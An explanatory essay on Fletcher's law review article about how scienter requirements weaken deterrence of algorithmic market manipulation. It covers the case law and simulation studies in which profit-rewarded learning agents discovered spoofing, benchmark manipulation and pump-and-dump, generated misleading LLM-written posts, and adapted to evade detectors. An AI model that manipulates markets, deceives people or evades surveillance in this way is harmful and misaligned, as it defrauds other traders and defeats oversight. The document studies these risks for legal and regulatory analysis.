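# Gina-Gail S. Fletcher's "Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation": market manipulation law and algorithms without intent

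## What US law requires to prove market manipulation

In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (*Vanderbilt Law Review*, 2021), the American law professor Gina-Gail S. Fletcher argues that US law deters market manipulation less and less now that algorithms, programs that decide when and how to place orders, do much of the trading. Deterrence works only if wrongdoers expect punishment, and punishing manipulation requires proof of scienter, the guilty state of mind that is an element of fraud and manipulation claims. An algorithm cannot legally have scienter, and the intent of the people behind it is nearly impossible to prove except in the most blatant cases. Anyone who wants to manipulate a market therefore has a reason to use an algorithm. Fletcher would drop the scienter requirement and base liability on the harm that trading does to the market. How much this would change the law depends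 on what prosecutors and regulators must prove today, which varies considerably between provisions.

### How traders move prices

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices securities, such as shares, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, under the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936. The main derivatives here are futures, which set a price now for a later sale, and swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments. Congress has outlawed the manipulation of commodity prices since the 1920s but has never defined it, as Gregory Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2016). Courts and agencies have had to define it instead.

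A modern exchange keeps an order book, an electronic list of outstanding bids to buy and offers to sell. Traders watch it because a large volume of bids suggests strong demand and a price about to rise. They also lawfully cancel their own orders all the time as conditions change. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. For example, a trader with ten contracts to sell might place bids for 500 just below the market price, wait for others to mistake these bids for real demand and raise their own, sell the ten at the higher price, and cancel the bids for 500.

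Other schemes need no fake orders. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference price that an exchange or publisher calculates, often from trading in the last minutes of the day. A trader with a large position that gains when the benchmark rises can buy heavily in those minutes to push it up, overpaying a little on the purchases but earning far more on the position. Traders call this banging or marking the close. It is a form of open-market manipulation, lawyers' term for manipulation through real, otherwise lawful trades, without false statements or sham transactions.

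### From carelessness to purpose

Scopino ranks the mental states by how hard they are to prove. Strict liability ranks lowest because it requires no mental state. For example, a commodity trading adviser who fails to register with the CFTC is liable whatever the reason.

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. In 2010 an error in a computer file led the Chicago firm Infinium to send 6,767 orders for crude oil futures in three seconds. The orders cost Infinium about a million dollars. The exchange, NYMEX, fined the firm $350,000 for failing to test, control and supervise its system properly, and did not have to show that anyone there meant to move the price of oil.

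Recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care in the face of a danger that the person knew of or that was obvious. A firm might be reckless, for example, if its staff saw its program cause sharp price swings on three successive mornings and switched it on again on the fourth. Courts disagree on the exact test. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit asks whether any reasonable person would have known of the danger. The Ninth Circuit, in securities cases, asks about the defendant's actual state of mind, which brings recklessness much closer to intent.

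A person acts with intent when they do something on purpose, aware of what they are doing. Specific intent means aiming to bring about the forbidden result, which in commodities law is an artificial price, one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Suppose a pension fund's trader must buy a million shares before the close and knows that so large an order will push the price up. That trader intends the purchase but only foresees the rise. Another trader could place an order that looks identical in the order book but intend the rise itself, because another position pays out on the closing price.

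### What each provision demands

| Provision | Conduct | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Trades that create activity in a security or move its price | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices in securities | Scienter; recklessness generally enough for deception, disputed for open-market trades |
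| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), with CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulative or deceptive devices in commodities and derivatives, including attempts | Intent or recklessness; recklessness disputed for open-market trades |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(3), with CFTC Rule 180.2 | Causing, or trying to cause, an artificial price | Specific intent |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(A) | Buying above the best offer or selling below the best bid | None |
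| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(B) | Disorderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing | Intent to cancel; recklessness is not enough |

Section 9 of the Exchange Act, on manipulation of security prices, first prohibits trades made to create a false appearance of activity. Section 9(a)(2) extends the prohibition to real trades. It covers a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. Large purchases also move prices, so moving the price is not an offence without that purpose.

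Section 10(b) is a catch-all ban on "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". Rule 10b-5 specifies that this covers schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements, and practices that operate as a fraud. The rule's text doesn't mention a mental state, but the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough, because the word "manipulative" in Section 10(b) connotes intentional or willful conduct. Lower courts have since accepted recklessness, at least in deception cases.

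The older offence in commodities law is price manipulation, now covered by section 6(c)(3) and Rule 180.2. FIA's *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019), a briefing from the futures industry's trade association, lists four elements: manipulative intent, the ability to influence the price, an artificial price, and proof that the defendant caused it. An attempt requires only the intent and an overt act to carry it out. The intent must be specific. Price manipulation is hard to prove, and the CFTC had won only one case in more than three decades when Congress intervened with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

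Dodd-Frank added section 6(c)(1), which copies its key phrase from section 10(b). The CFTC implemented it through Rule 180.1, which it explained in *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011). The rule prohibits fraud and fraud-based manipulation by anyone acting "intentionally or recklessly". The CFTC does not have to prove an artificial price, an intent to create one, any effect on the market, or harm to anyone in it, so on paper this claim is far easier to bring than a price manipulation claim.

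Section 4c(a)(5), also from Dodd-Frank, bans three disruptive practices. One is spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel. CFTC guidance from 2013, which the federal court quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, therefore requires a mental state "beyond recklessness". The ban on violating bids and offers, meaning buying at more than the lowest available offer or selling at less than the highest bid, requires no guilty mind. It is the only rule in the table that would catch an algorithm without any inquiry into intent. But, as Scopino notes, it does not apply on platforms that match orders automatically. Those platforms are now the norm, and they are where algorithms trade.

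### Whether recklessness is enough

The dispute over Rule 180.1 is about open-market trades. Few people object to liability for reckless lies, but many object to holding traders liable for real purchases at real prices on the grounds that they were reckless about the effect on the market.

Congress used the words of section 10(b), so the CFTC modelled its rule on Rule 10b-5 and adopted the same recklessness standard. The agency said securities precedents would guide but not control it, because derivatives markets work differently, and that it would read the statute flexibly to serve its remedial purpose. The statute's history also supports a recklessness standard, since a new offence that still required specific intent would have changed little. Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the provision, told the Senate in 2010 that specific intent was "a very difficult standard to prove".

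Industry groups opposed this during the rulemaking. A committee of the American Bar Association wanted to limit liability to deceit specifically intended to cause artificial prices, and warned that anything less would be "dangerously vague". The exchange operator CME Group argued that traders would not have fair notice of what was illegal. The CFTC replied that courts had rejected the same objection to Rule 10b-5 many times.

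Yeres, Houck and Stuart (2019), all then lawyers at Clifford Chance, make the defence bar's case most fully in *A Bridge Too Far*. They accept that Congress imported section 10(b), but argue that it also imported the case law, including a distinction that the CFTC overlooked. Courts had allowed recklessness in deception cases, but on their reading three influential appeals courts had required specific intent for open-market trades. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Markowski v. SEC* (2001) that liability depended entirely on whether the investor had an investment purpose or meant solely to affect the price. The Second Circuit observed in *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007) that intent can be the only thing that separates legitimate trading from manipulation. They also quote Senator Cantwell, who in 2009 promised the CFTC "the same anti-manipulation standard currently employed by the SEC".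 Finally, they cite the CFTC's own *Indiana Farm Bureau* decision of 1982, in which it called specific intent indispensable to price manipulation and warned that a weaker standard would "wreak havoc with the marketplace".

The precedents are a little less decisive than the three lawyers suggest. *Markowski* and *ATSI* both concerned alleged schemes to move a price on purpose, so neither court had to decide how to treat a merely reckless trader. The reasoning behind them is harder to rebut. Someone can be reckless about whether a statement is true, but placing a genuine order involves no statement. If the fault lies in ignoring an obvious risk that the price will move, then the pension fund buying its million shares is also at fault. A recklessness standard for open-market trades needs a way to tell which price movements are wrongful, and the text of Rule 180.1 does not provide one.

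Courts have not settled whether recklessness is enough. In *CFTC v. Kraft Foods* (2015), which concerned the food company's purchases of wheat futures, a federal district court in Chicago held that the CFTC could proceed on a theory of recklessness. Yeres and colleagues criticize the court, with some justification, for relying only on cases about misstatements and omissions and not discussing a contrary ruling from its own appeals court. At the start of 2019, *Kraft* was still the only decision to apply the recklessness standard to open-market trades. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened the CFTC's position by ending the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The agency still has some support, because section 6(c)(1) expressly directs it to write rules.

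### CFTC v. Wilson and DRW

Even if intent is what turns a lawful trade into manipulation, proving that a trader set out to move a price is not enough. The CFTC lost when it argued otherwise in its case against Don Wilson, a prominent Chicago trader, and his firm DRW.

The case concerned the IDEX contract, an interest-rate swap future on the NASDAQ OMX Futures Exchange. Its designers meant it to match an ordinary swap, a private deal in which one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other a floating one. DRW worked out that the future was worth more than the swap because its holders settled their gains and losses in cash every day. When rates rose, the buyer received cash and could invest it at the higher rate, and when rates fell, the buyer owed cash and could borrow it at the lower rate. This small advantage added up over years. DRW began buying the future in 2010.

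Hardly anyone besides DRW traded the contract. To set the official settlement price on days without trades, the exchange took into account bids entered during a fifteen-minute window in the afternoon. For several months in 2011, DRW entered bids in that window that were above the rate on ordinary swaps but below what it thought the contract was worth. The settlement price rose, and because the contract settled daily, the rise put cash in DRW's account. The CFTC sued DRW in 2013 for manipulation and attempted manipulation. It argued that DRW had bid to push up the settlement price for the benefit of its own position, and that the resulting price was artificial.

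Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case without a jury in New York, rejected the theory in November 2018. He held that to prove completed manipulation, the CFTC had to establish all four elements, including an artificial price as a separate fact. To prove attempted manipulation, it had to show that DRW intended to cause an artificial price, and intent to affect the price was not enough. The CFTC proved neither. Anyone could accept DRW's bids, and DRW would have had to honour the trade. The CFTC had no convincing evidence that the settlement price had moved away from the contract's real value rather than towards it. Its expert inferred that the price was artificial from DRW's motive for bidding, which Sullivan called "circular". DRW also honestly believed that it was bidding less than the contract was worth, so it could hardly have intended to cause a price that supply and demand would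 not support.

Aitan Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* says that Wilson admitted trying to move the price and succeeded. The CFTC therefore had the evidence of intent that it usually lacks, but it still lost. Fletcher's earlier article on open-market manipulation, *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, took the defeat as a sign that regulators must show harm to the market as well as intent.

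The ruling is limited because DRW's bids came before Rule 180.1 took effect on August 15, 2011. Sullivan therefore applied the older law, which requires proof of an artificial price. Under the new rule, the CFTC would not have had to prove one, but it would still have had to explain why a bid that anyone was free to accept was manipulative.

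## Why a self-learning trading algorithm leaves no intent to prove

In the DRW case, the CFTC knew who had decided to bid and could ask him why. When an algorithm selects the trades, there may be no such person to question, which is why Fletcher argues that the scienter requirement weakens deterrence.

Software cannot supply scienter because the law does not recognize AI as an entity that could be liable. Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, compare holding AI accountable to holding a telephone accountable. Courts attribute to a company what its employees knew and intended, but an algorithm is not an employee, so a court has nothing to attribute to the firm unless some person there had a guilty mind.

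Fletcher's more doubtful claim is that regulators can hardly ever prove what that person intended, except in the most blatant cases. She applies it to trading algorithms in general, but it is much more convincing for some algorithms than for others.

### Preset and learning algorithms

A preset algorithm follows rules that people wrote. For example, it might sell ten contracts whenever the price rises by a certain amount. A learning algorithm instead receives a goal, such as profit, and works out its own strategy. As Fletcher and Le explain, it builds a model from data, improves the model by trial and error, and takes in new data as they arrive. Its programmers often do not know how it reaches a decision.

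Suppose a learning algorithm has ten contracts to sell and tries out different orders. On some attempts it also places large bids, other traders raise theirs, and it sells at a better price. It does better still when it cancels the large bids before anyone accepts them, because it avoids buying contracts it doesn't need. After enough repetitions it does this routinely. The algorithm has learned to spoof, although nobody told it to deceive anyone and no line of its code describes the strategy. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether algorithms learn such strategies. If they do, investigators face the black box problem, which is that even developers find it hard to explain or predict what a learning algorithm does. Investigators then lack much of the evidence they would normally look for.

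| Evidence | Preset algorithm | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A request for a program that carries out the scheme | A request for a program that makes money |
| Code | Rules for placing and cancelling each order | A training procedure and a mass of learned numbers |
| Messages | Discussion of how the scheme works | Possibly nothing, since nobody designed a scheme |
| Trading records | A pattern that follows from rules someone chose | The same pattern, but no rule that anyone chose |

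According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, the law professor Tom Lin likewise argues that corporate and securities laws were designed to oversee people with "discernable bad intentions" and are hard to apply to algorithms that make their own decisions without a culpable mental state.

Opacity is only part of the problem. If engineers could explain every decision a learning algorithm made, investigators would know how it spoofed, but they still would not have found a person who wanted it to. If someone did want it to, one careless e-mail might prove that without any explanation of the algorithm. Opacity matters more when asking what the firm could have foreseen. Fletcher and Le point out that reading a model's code doesn't show much about how it will behave among other traders. An algorithm trained on data from one period can also behave badly once the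 market changes, so a firm may test its algorithm in good faith and still miss the problem.

### Coscia and Athena

Preset algorithms helped to convict the commodities trader Michael Coscia. In August 2011 he began trading with two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which Jeremiah Park had designed at his request. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction, describes one cycle in copper futures. The programs offered five contracts for sale just above the market price, then placed large bids at rising prices until the five sold. Next they bid for five contracts at a slightly lower price and offered 184 for sale, which pushed the price down until the small bid went through. Then they cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and made Coscia $1.4 million.

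The spoofing charge depended on whether Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Cancelling alone proves little, since, as Coscia pointed out, high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court answered that a trader may cancel a lawful order if something happens later, but that Coscia never meant to trade on his large orders.

Park gave the most direct evidence, testifying that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when anyone filled part of one, or once the small orders had gone through. The trading records fitted this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Of the large orders, 0.57% stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65%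 of those from other high-frequency traders. The CFTC had asked Coscia in a deposition why the programs protected only the large orders from being filled. He answered, "That's just how it was programmed." A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Athena Capital Research, a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, used real trades instead of decoys. The SEC (2014) described its action against Athena as the first high-frequency manipulation case. NASDAQ ends each day with an auction that sets closing prices. When a stock had more orders to buy than to sell, Athena would enter an order to sell in the auction and then buy the stock on the ordinary market in the last two seconds of trading. The buying pushed up the closing price, at which Athena then sold. An algorithm code-named Gravy did this almost every trading day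 from June to December 2009, and its trades made up more than 70% of NASDAQ volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds.

Athena's staff called this "owning the game" in internal e-mails, which the SEC cited as a sign that the firm knew how it affected prices. The firm had also built algorithms called Collars to put its auction orders ahead of other traders'. Athena settled for $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court decided whether this evidence proved scienter.

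Both cases fit Fletcher's exception for blatant wrongdoing, but they suggest that a preset algorithm can make intent easier to prove if investigators obtain the code. A trader who cancels an order by hand can claim a change of mind, whereas Coscia's programs contained the decision to cancel before they placed the order. Writing a scheme into a program hides very little, so the concern that algorithms can hide intent applies mainly to learning algorithms.

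### Inferring intent

A defender of existing law can reply that prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of a defendant's state of mind. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged this in Coscia's case and let the jury infer intent from circumstantial evidence. Courts could do the same with learning algorithms by looking at the decisions people made before and after launching them.

A firm's intent may be evident from how it designs, deploys and supervises an algorithm, even if nobody examines how the algorithm makes decisions. Suppose a firm holds a large position that pays out on a closing price. It trains an algorithm to maximize the value of that position, lets it trade only in the last few minutes of the day, and removes the usual limits on order size. A jury could reasonably conclude that the firm aimed to manipulate the close, even though nobody wrote that down. The decision to deploy can be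 just as revealing if the firm's own tests had shown the algorithm placing large orders and cancelling them. So can a failure to stop it after an exchange has complained.

This is a good answer to the claim that learning algorithms leave no evidence at all, but it is weaker without testimony like Park's. Of the six items of evidence the court listed against Coscia, four were statistics about orders, cancellations and trades, which investigators could calculate for any algorithm, and two came from Park's testimony. The statistics showed that the large orders worked as decoys, and Park connected the decoys to what Coscia had asked for. Without that connection, the same statistics would show what an algorithm did but not what its owner wanted. The owner's goal of making money would not prove intent to manipulate, because every lawful trading firm has that goal. Coscia's answer in the deposition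 was unconvincing because he had chosen the rules, but the owner of a learning algorithm might give a similar answer truthfully.

Fletcher and Le therefore say that proving a programmer's intent or recklessness is "not a straightforward feat". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a *New York Law Journal* article in which four of its lawyers who work on enforcement cases consider how section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute might apply to AI-driven trading. They discuss the difficulty of proving intent when algorithms develop manipulative patterns on their own, and cite academic studies in which AI agents did so.

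How much one can infer about intent therefore depends on how much the people involved knew. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, made a similar distinction in a speech at Yale Law School, *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024). Speaking for himself rather than the agency, he borrowed three categories from Robin Feldman and former SEC commissioner Kara Stein: programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm. Programmable harm, where someone optimizes an algorithm to manipulate, is plain fraud and would include Coscia's conduct. The other two categories are harder to handle under the law.

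### When the firm knew the risk

Suppose a firm's engineers report that, in tests, its learning algorithm sometimes places large orders and cancels them in a way that looks like spoofing. The firm does not want spoofing, but it launches the algorithm without fixing the problem because it wants the profits.

Gensler would treat this as predictable harm and ask whether the firm showed "reckless or knowing disregard" of foreseeable risks. On this view, firms must build guardrails that reflect the rules on spoofing and fraud, test them before launch, and keep monitoring afterwards. Changes the algorithm makes by itself do not excuse the firm, because it knowingly deployed something that would change.

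Gensler also asked whether the firm had acted reasonably, but that is a test for negligence, which is not enough for liability under section 10(b). The firm in the example was probably reckless, since it knew of a specific danger and went ahead, but even recklessness may not make it liable.

Recklessness does not satisfy the anti-spoofing provision. If the firm knew that the algorithm would almost always cancel its large orders, a court might find that the firm intended the cancellations. Knowing only that the algorithm might cancel them is weaker evidence of intent. Rules 10b-5 and 180.1 look more promising because both accept recklessness, at least for deception. But intent would still matter under these rules. The Seventh Circuit found Coscia's scheme deceitful because he intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. If nobody at the firm had that intention, a court would have to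 find the deception in the pattern of orders.

An algorithm that learned to trade as Athena did would raise the unresolved dispute over open-market manipulation. Yeres, Houck and Stuart defend a reading under which recklessness would not be enough for liability. In futures markets, the CFTC could instead use the ban on disorderly trading in the closing period, which covers reckless conduct.

The firm's liability might also depend on which court heard the case. The Ninth Circuit's focus on the defendant's actual state of mind could favour a firm that never tested for spoofing and so never learned of the danger. The Sixth Circuit's reasonable-person test would be less favourable to that firm. As more studies show trading algorithms learning to manipulate, firms will find it harder to argue that the danger was not obvious.

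### When nobody saw it coming

Suppose a firm tests its algorithm thoroughly, finds nothing wrong, and monitors it after launch. Market conditions change, and the algorithm begins to spoof. The firm notices within hours and shuts it down. Nobody at the firm intended the spoofing, knew about it in advance or ignored an obvious danger, so there is no intent or recklessness for regulators to prove, however much evidence they gather.

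Other traders would still lose money if an algorithm learned to manipulate the market by itself. One trading executive testified that his firm probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars" because of Coscia, and the loss would have been just as large if Coscia's programs had learned the same pattern by themselves.

Gensler did not have a full answer to truly unpredictable harm, and said that some of it would "play out in the courts". He thought that most opportunities for manipulation were programmable or predictable. He may have been right in early 2024, but his view gives little reassurance about algorithms that learn more independently.

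Supervision rules partly address this problem. FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers under SEC oversight, requires people who design or supervise its member firms' stock-trading algorithms to register and pass an exam. Firms must also have a reasonable system of supervision. In 2020 the CFTC adopted principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions, but Fletcher and Le worry that such general principles may end up regulating nothing. Even strict supervision rules would catch only firms that supervise poorly, as Infinium did, and the careful firm in the example has broken no supervision rules.

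The SEC has also punished firms for what people said about faulty software. In 2011 it charged three AXA Rosenberg entities with fraud for concealing an error in an investment model that had cost clients $217 million. In 2018 it charged the automated adviser Wealthfront over false statements about a tax-saving strategy. In 31% of the accounts using the strategy, Wealthfront's software had failed to flag certain trades that can undo the tax benefit. In both cases the SEC could point to a human lie or misstatement, which it could not do against a firm that told the truth about an algorithm it had tested properly.

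### The effect on deterrence

The last part of Fletcher's argument is about incentives, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a trader who cares only about money can make $1 million from a scheme, and keeps that gain even if regulators succeed in imposing a $5 million penalty. If the chance of a penalty is 30%, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. The scheme loses $500,000 on average, so the trader doesn't attempt it. If a learning algorithm cuts the chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $500,000, and the scheme makes $500,000 on average.

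The trader's decision changes when the chance of a penalty falls below 20%, which is the gain divided by the penalty. The law could therefore keep the scienter requirement and restore deterrence by raising the penalty. At a 10% chance, any penalty above $10 million would deter the trader. But the required penalty grows quickly as the chance of punishment shrinks, exceeding $100 million at 1%, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. Prison changes the calculation for individuals, as it did for Coscia, but criminal convictions also require proof of intent.

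How far the real chance falls depends on how the trader uses the algorithm. A trader who wants to manipulate without leaving evidence cannot describe the scheme to the programmers or write it into the code. The trader has to choose a goal and training data that make manipulation likely, then hope that the algorithm learns to manipulate. Those choices may themselves look suspicious. If the algorithm learns to manipulate only half the time, and regulators can punish only actual manipulation, the average profit in the example drops to $250,000, before the cost of building the algorithm. Using a learning algorithm to conceal intent is less attractive than the simple calculation suggests, though it can still be profitable.

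Another reason Fletcher worries about weak deterrence is that algorithmic manipulation can threaten the stability of the whole market. The paper cites "mini-flash crashes", brief and sudden price collapses that have been linked to manipulation. An algorithm can contribute to such a crash even if no one wanted it to.

The calculation does not describe a firm that saw no warning signs, because that firm never weighed whether to manipulate. The law can influence how carefully such a firm checks an algorithm for problems before launching it. The scienter requirement gives the firm little reason to check more carefully, and where liability depends on what the firm actually knew, it gives the firm some reason not to check at all.

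## Whether algorithms learn to manipulate without being told to

Fletcher's argument matters most if an algorithm can learn to manipulate a market without anyone planning it. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. In several of these simulations, programs rewarded only for profit learned to move prices in ways that could get a human trader prosecuted.

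### Pushing a benchmark

Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, reports experiments conducted with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman on whether an algorithm would learn to manipulate a benchmark. In an early version of the simulated market, described in Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy by hand. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single security through an order book for 10,000 time steps. The security's true value drifts around 100,000 price units, and each trader has only a rough idea of it. The ordinary traders also have private reasons to buy or sell. Each one sets a price by taking its own valuation and adding or subtracting a random profit margin of up to 1,000 units. The benchmark is the volume-weighted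 average price, which is the average trade price weighted by the number of units traded at each price.

The manipulator also held a contract outside the market, equivalent to 40 units of the security, that paid out on the benchmark. It could shift its order prices by up to 5,000 price units in whichever direction helped the contract. In every market setting the researchers tried, it settled on a shift of 2,500. When a higher benchmark helped the contract, it would therefore bid 1,500 to 2,500 price units above its estimate of the security's value.

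In later experiments, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*) gave the manipulator's role to a learning algorithm and studied it alongside the hand-written strategy. They used two methods to train it to maximize profit, without telling it to influence the benchmark. A deep Q-network estimates how much reward each action on a fixed list will eventually bring and picks the best. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses one neural network to choose an action from a continuous range, such as any price between two limits, and another to score the choice so that the first can improve. Under both methods, the algorithm learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark far enough for the contract to earn more than the trades lost. Rauterberg counts these as two distinct proofs that such learning is possible, because the team developed the two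 algorithms independently.

An invented example shows why the strategy is profitable. Suppose a firm holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 1,000,000 units. Other traders exchange 360,000 units at $100.00, and the firm's algorithm buys 40,000 at $100.50. The algorithm accounts for a tenth of the volume and overpays by $0.50 per unit, so the benchmark rises by $0.05. The firm loses $20,000 by overpaying and gains $50,000 on the contract, for a net profit of $30,000.

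With these simple assumptions, the scheme makes money whenever the contract covers more than the 400,000 units that go into the benchmark. Many real markets meet that condition. Zhang (2019) points out that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades behind it.

In these experiments, people linked the algorithm to the contract by counting the contract's payoff as part of the algorithm's profit, but nobody planned the manipulation. A firm could easily do the same in good faith, since it cares about total profit. But if the firm judged the algorithm on its trades alone, the algorithm would not be rewarded for making losing trades. A prosecutor could therefore use the firm's choice of goal as evidence of intent.

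### Who pays for it

The ordinary traders in the simulation did better with a manipulator in the market, because it lost money to them by buying at high prices or selling at low ones. In the invented example, whoever sold the 40,000 units at $100.50 received an extra $20,000. The other party to the contract lost $50,000, perhaps without ever trading in that market.

Shearer and colleagues measured these effects as surplus, the difference between what a unit is worth to a trader and its price. The manipulator's surplus from trading fell by more than the other traders' surplus rose, because its distorted prices drew them into trades that made no sense at normal prices. Adding the manipulator's gain on the contract made the overall change positive. But that total leaves out the other party to the contract, whom the researchers did not simulate. If one party's gain on the contract is the other's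 loss, the two cancel out, leaving the net loss from trading.

The people who trade with the manipulator are best placed to notice its odd prices, but they have no financial reason to report it unless they also hold contracts tied to the benchmark. Coscia's competitors, by contrast, lost money from his spoofing. Contract holders have a reason to complain, but they would first have to notice an error of five cents in a hundred dollars.

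### Spoofing as the best strategy

In early research on spoofing, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to model spoofers in *Learning Unfair Trading*. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that the earlier researchers defined the manipulative actions in advance and the program learned only when to use them.

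David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) studied unintentional spoofing and proposed a way to inhibit it during training. Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) reports that the earlier work showed a sufficiently capable program can discover that spoofing is its most profitable policy if other traders pay attention to the order book. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) adds that the program must be able to place and cancel limit orders, which wait in the book at a stated price. Neither condition is unusual in a modern market.

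In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when spoofing would be the best strategy available, rather than training one particular algorithm. Their approach is more general because any algorithm able to find the best strategy would learn to spoof under those conditions. García Arenas develops the same model in a 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

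The trader in the model is a market maker, who posts both bids and offers and earns the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer. Its algorithm's objective is to increase its wealth, with a penalty for holding a large inventory. The algorithm receives data on its inventory and on whether the order book is tilted towards buyers or sellers. It can choose only from ordinary orders, none of which is labelled as manipulation.

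Suppose the market maker owns more shares than it wants. It could offer some for sale and wait, or it could first post a large bid to tilt the book towards buyers, so that its shares sell faster. In April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 44% chance of going through within five seconds when the book was tilted towards sellers, and a 58% chance when it was tilted towards buyers. For Cisco, the chances were 7% and 18%.

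The main risk is that someone accepts the large bid and leaves the market maker with even more shares, so manipulation is more often the best strategy for a market maker that tolerates a large inventory. It also requires orders big enough to tilt the book and a spread wide enough to make limit orders worthwhile. As the spread narrows, the algorithm is less likely to learn to manipulate, and with no spread it would not learn to. For each of the six Nasdaq stocks they examined, the researchers found a level of inventory tolerance at which manipulation was the best strategy. When two market makers' algorithms learned while trading against each other, they came to coordinate, with one taking advantage of a book the other had tilted.

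These results are in one respect more worrying than the benchmark experiments, because ordinary market making gives the algorithm enough reason to manipulate, even without an outside contract. But a real algorithm might never find the best strategy. The model also bases other traders' reactions on past data and holds them fixed. If spoofing became common, an imbalanced order book would predict future prices less well, and traders would probably react to it less.

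An algorithm might also learn to avoid detection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing strategy adapted to evade a series of improving detectors. The strategy became less effective at spoofing as it adapted, which suggests that surveillance can reduce the damage even when it catches no one.

### Pump and dump

Pump and dump means driving up the price of something you own and then selling it. Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated a market in which this can work through trading alone. They assumed that a trade's lasting effect on the price grows more slowly than its size. With the figures they chose, ten equal purchases raise the price about eight times as much as selling the total in one trade lowers it. They gave a reinforcement-learning program (DDPG) 21 steps to trade, required it to finish with no holdings, and gave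 it no information about how trades affect prices. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

The program made money when prices were moderately volatile. But at a realistic level of volatility, estimated from Microsoft's share price, no strategy earned a reliable profit, not even those the researchers had calculated with full knowledge of the market. The reward formula also favoured buying at each step, and with one sign reversed the program learned to sell first instead. The designers had therefore partly chosen the pattern, so the result is weaker evidence of spontaneous manipulation than the benchmark experiments.

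In Byrd's 2025 experiment, a reinforcement-learning program traded eight stocks and an index fund in a replay of real Nasdaq orders. With each trade, it also chose a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and Meta's language model Llama 3.2 wrote a social media post in that mood. A second program, which followed fixed rules, read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded on their tone. The learning program was rewarded for increases in the value of its portfolio and had no information about what the mood setting did.

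The program learned to choose moods for its posts that led the other program to trade in its favour. Its average profit was about $803 a day, 50% more than the $533 it made when it could not post. But the results varied a lot. For Apple, the average was $893 with a standard deviation of $1,664. With only 180 trials across all nine securities, part of the improvement could be luck. Byrd also measured profits only on the first program's training data, and the other program could not learn to distrust the posts.

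A firm might find it harder to escape liability for such posts than for trades alone. One post falsely claimed that 10,000 shares were being unloaded within minutes, and courts generally accept recklessness as a sufficient state of mind in cases about false statements. A firm that lets a language model write about the stocks it is trading would struggle to argue that the risk of false statements wasn't obvious.

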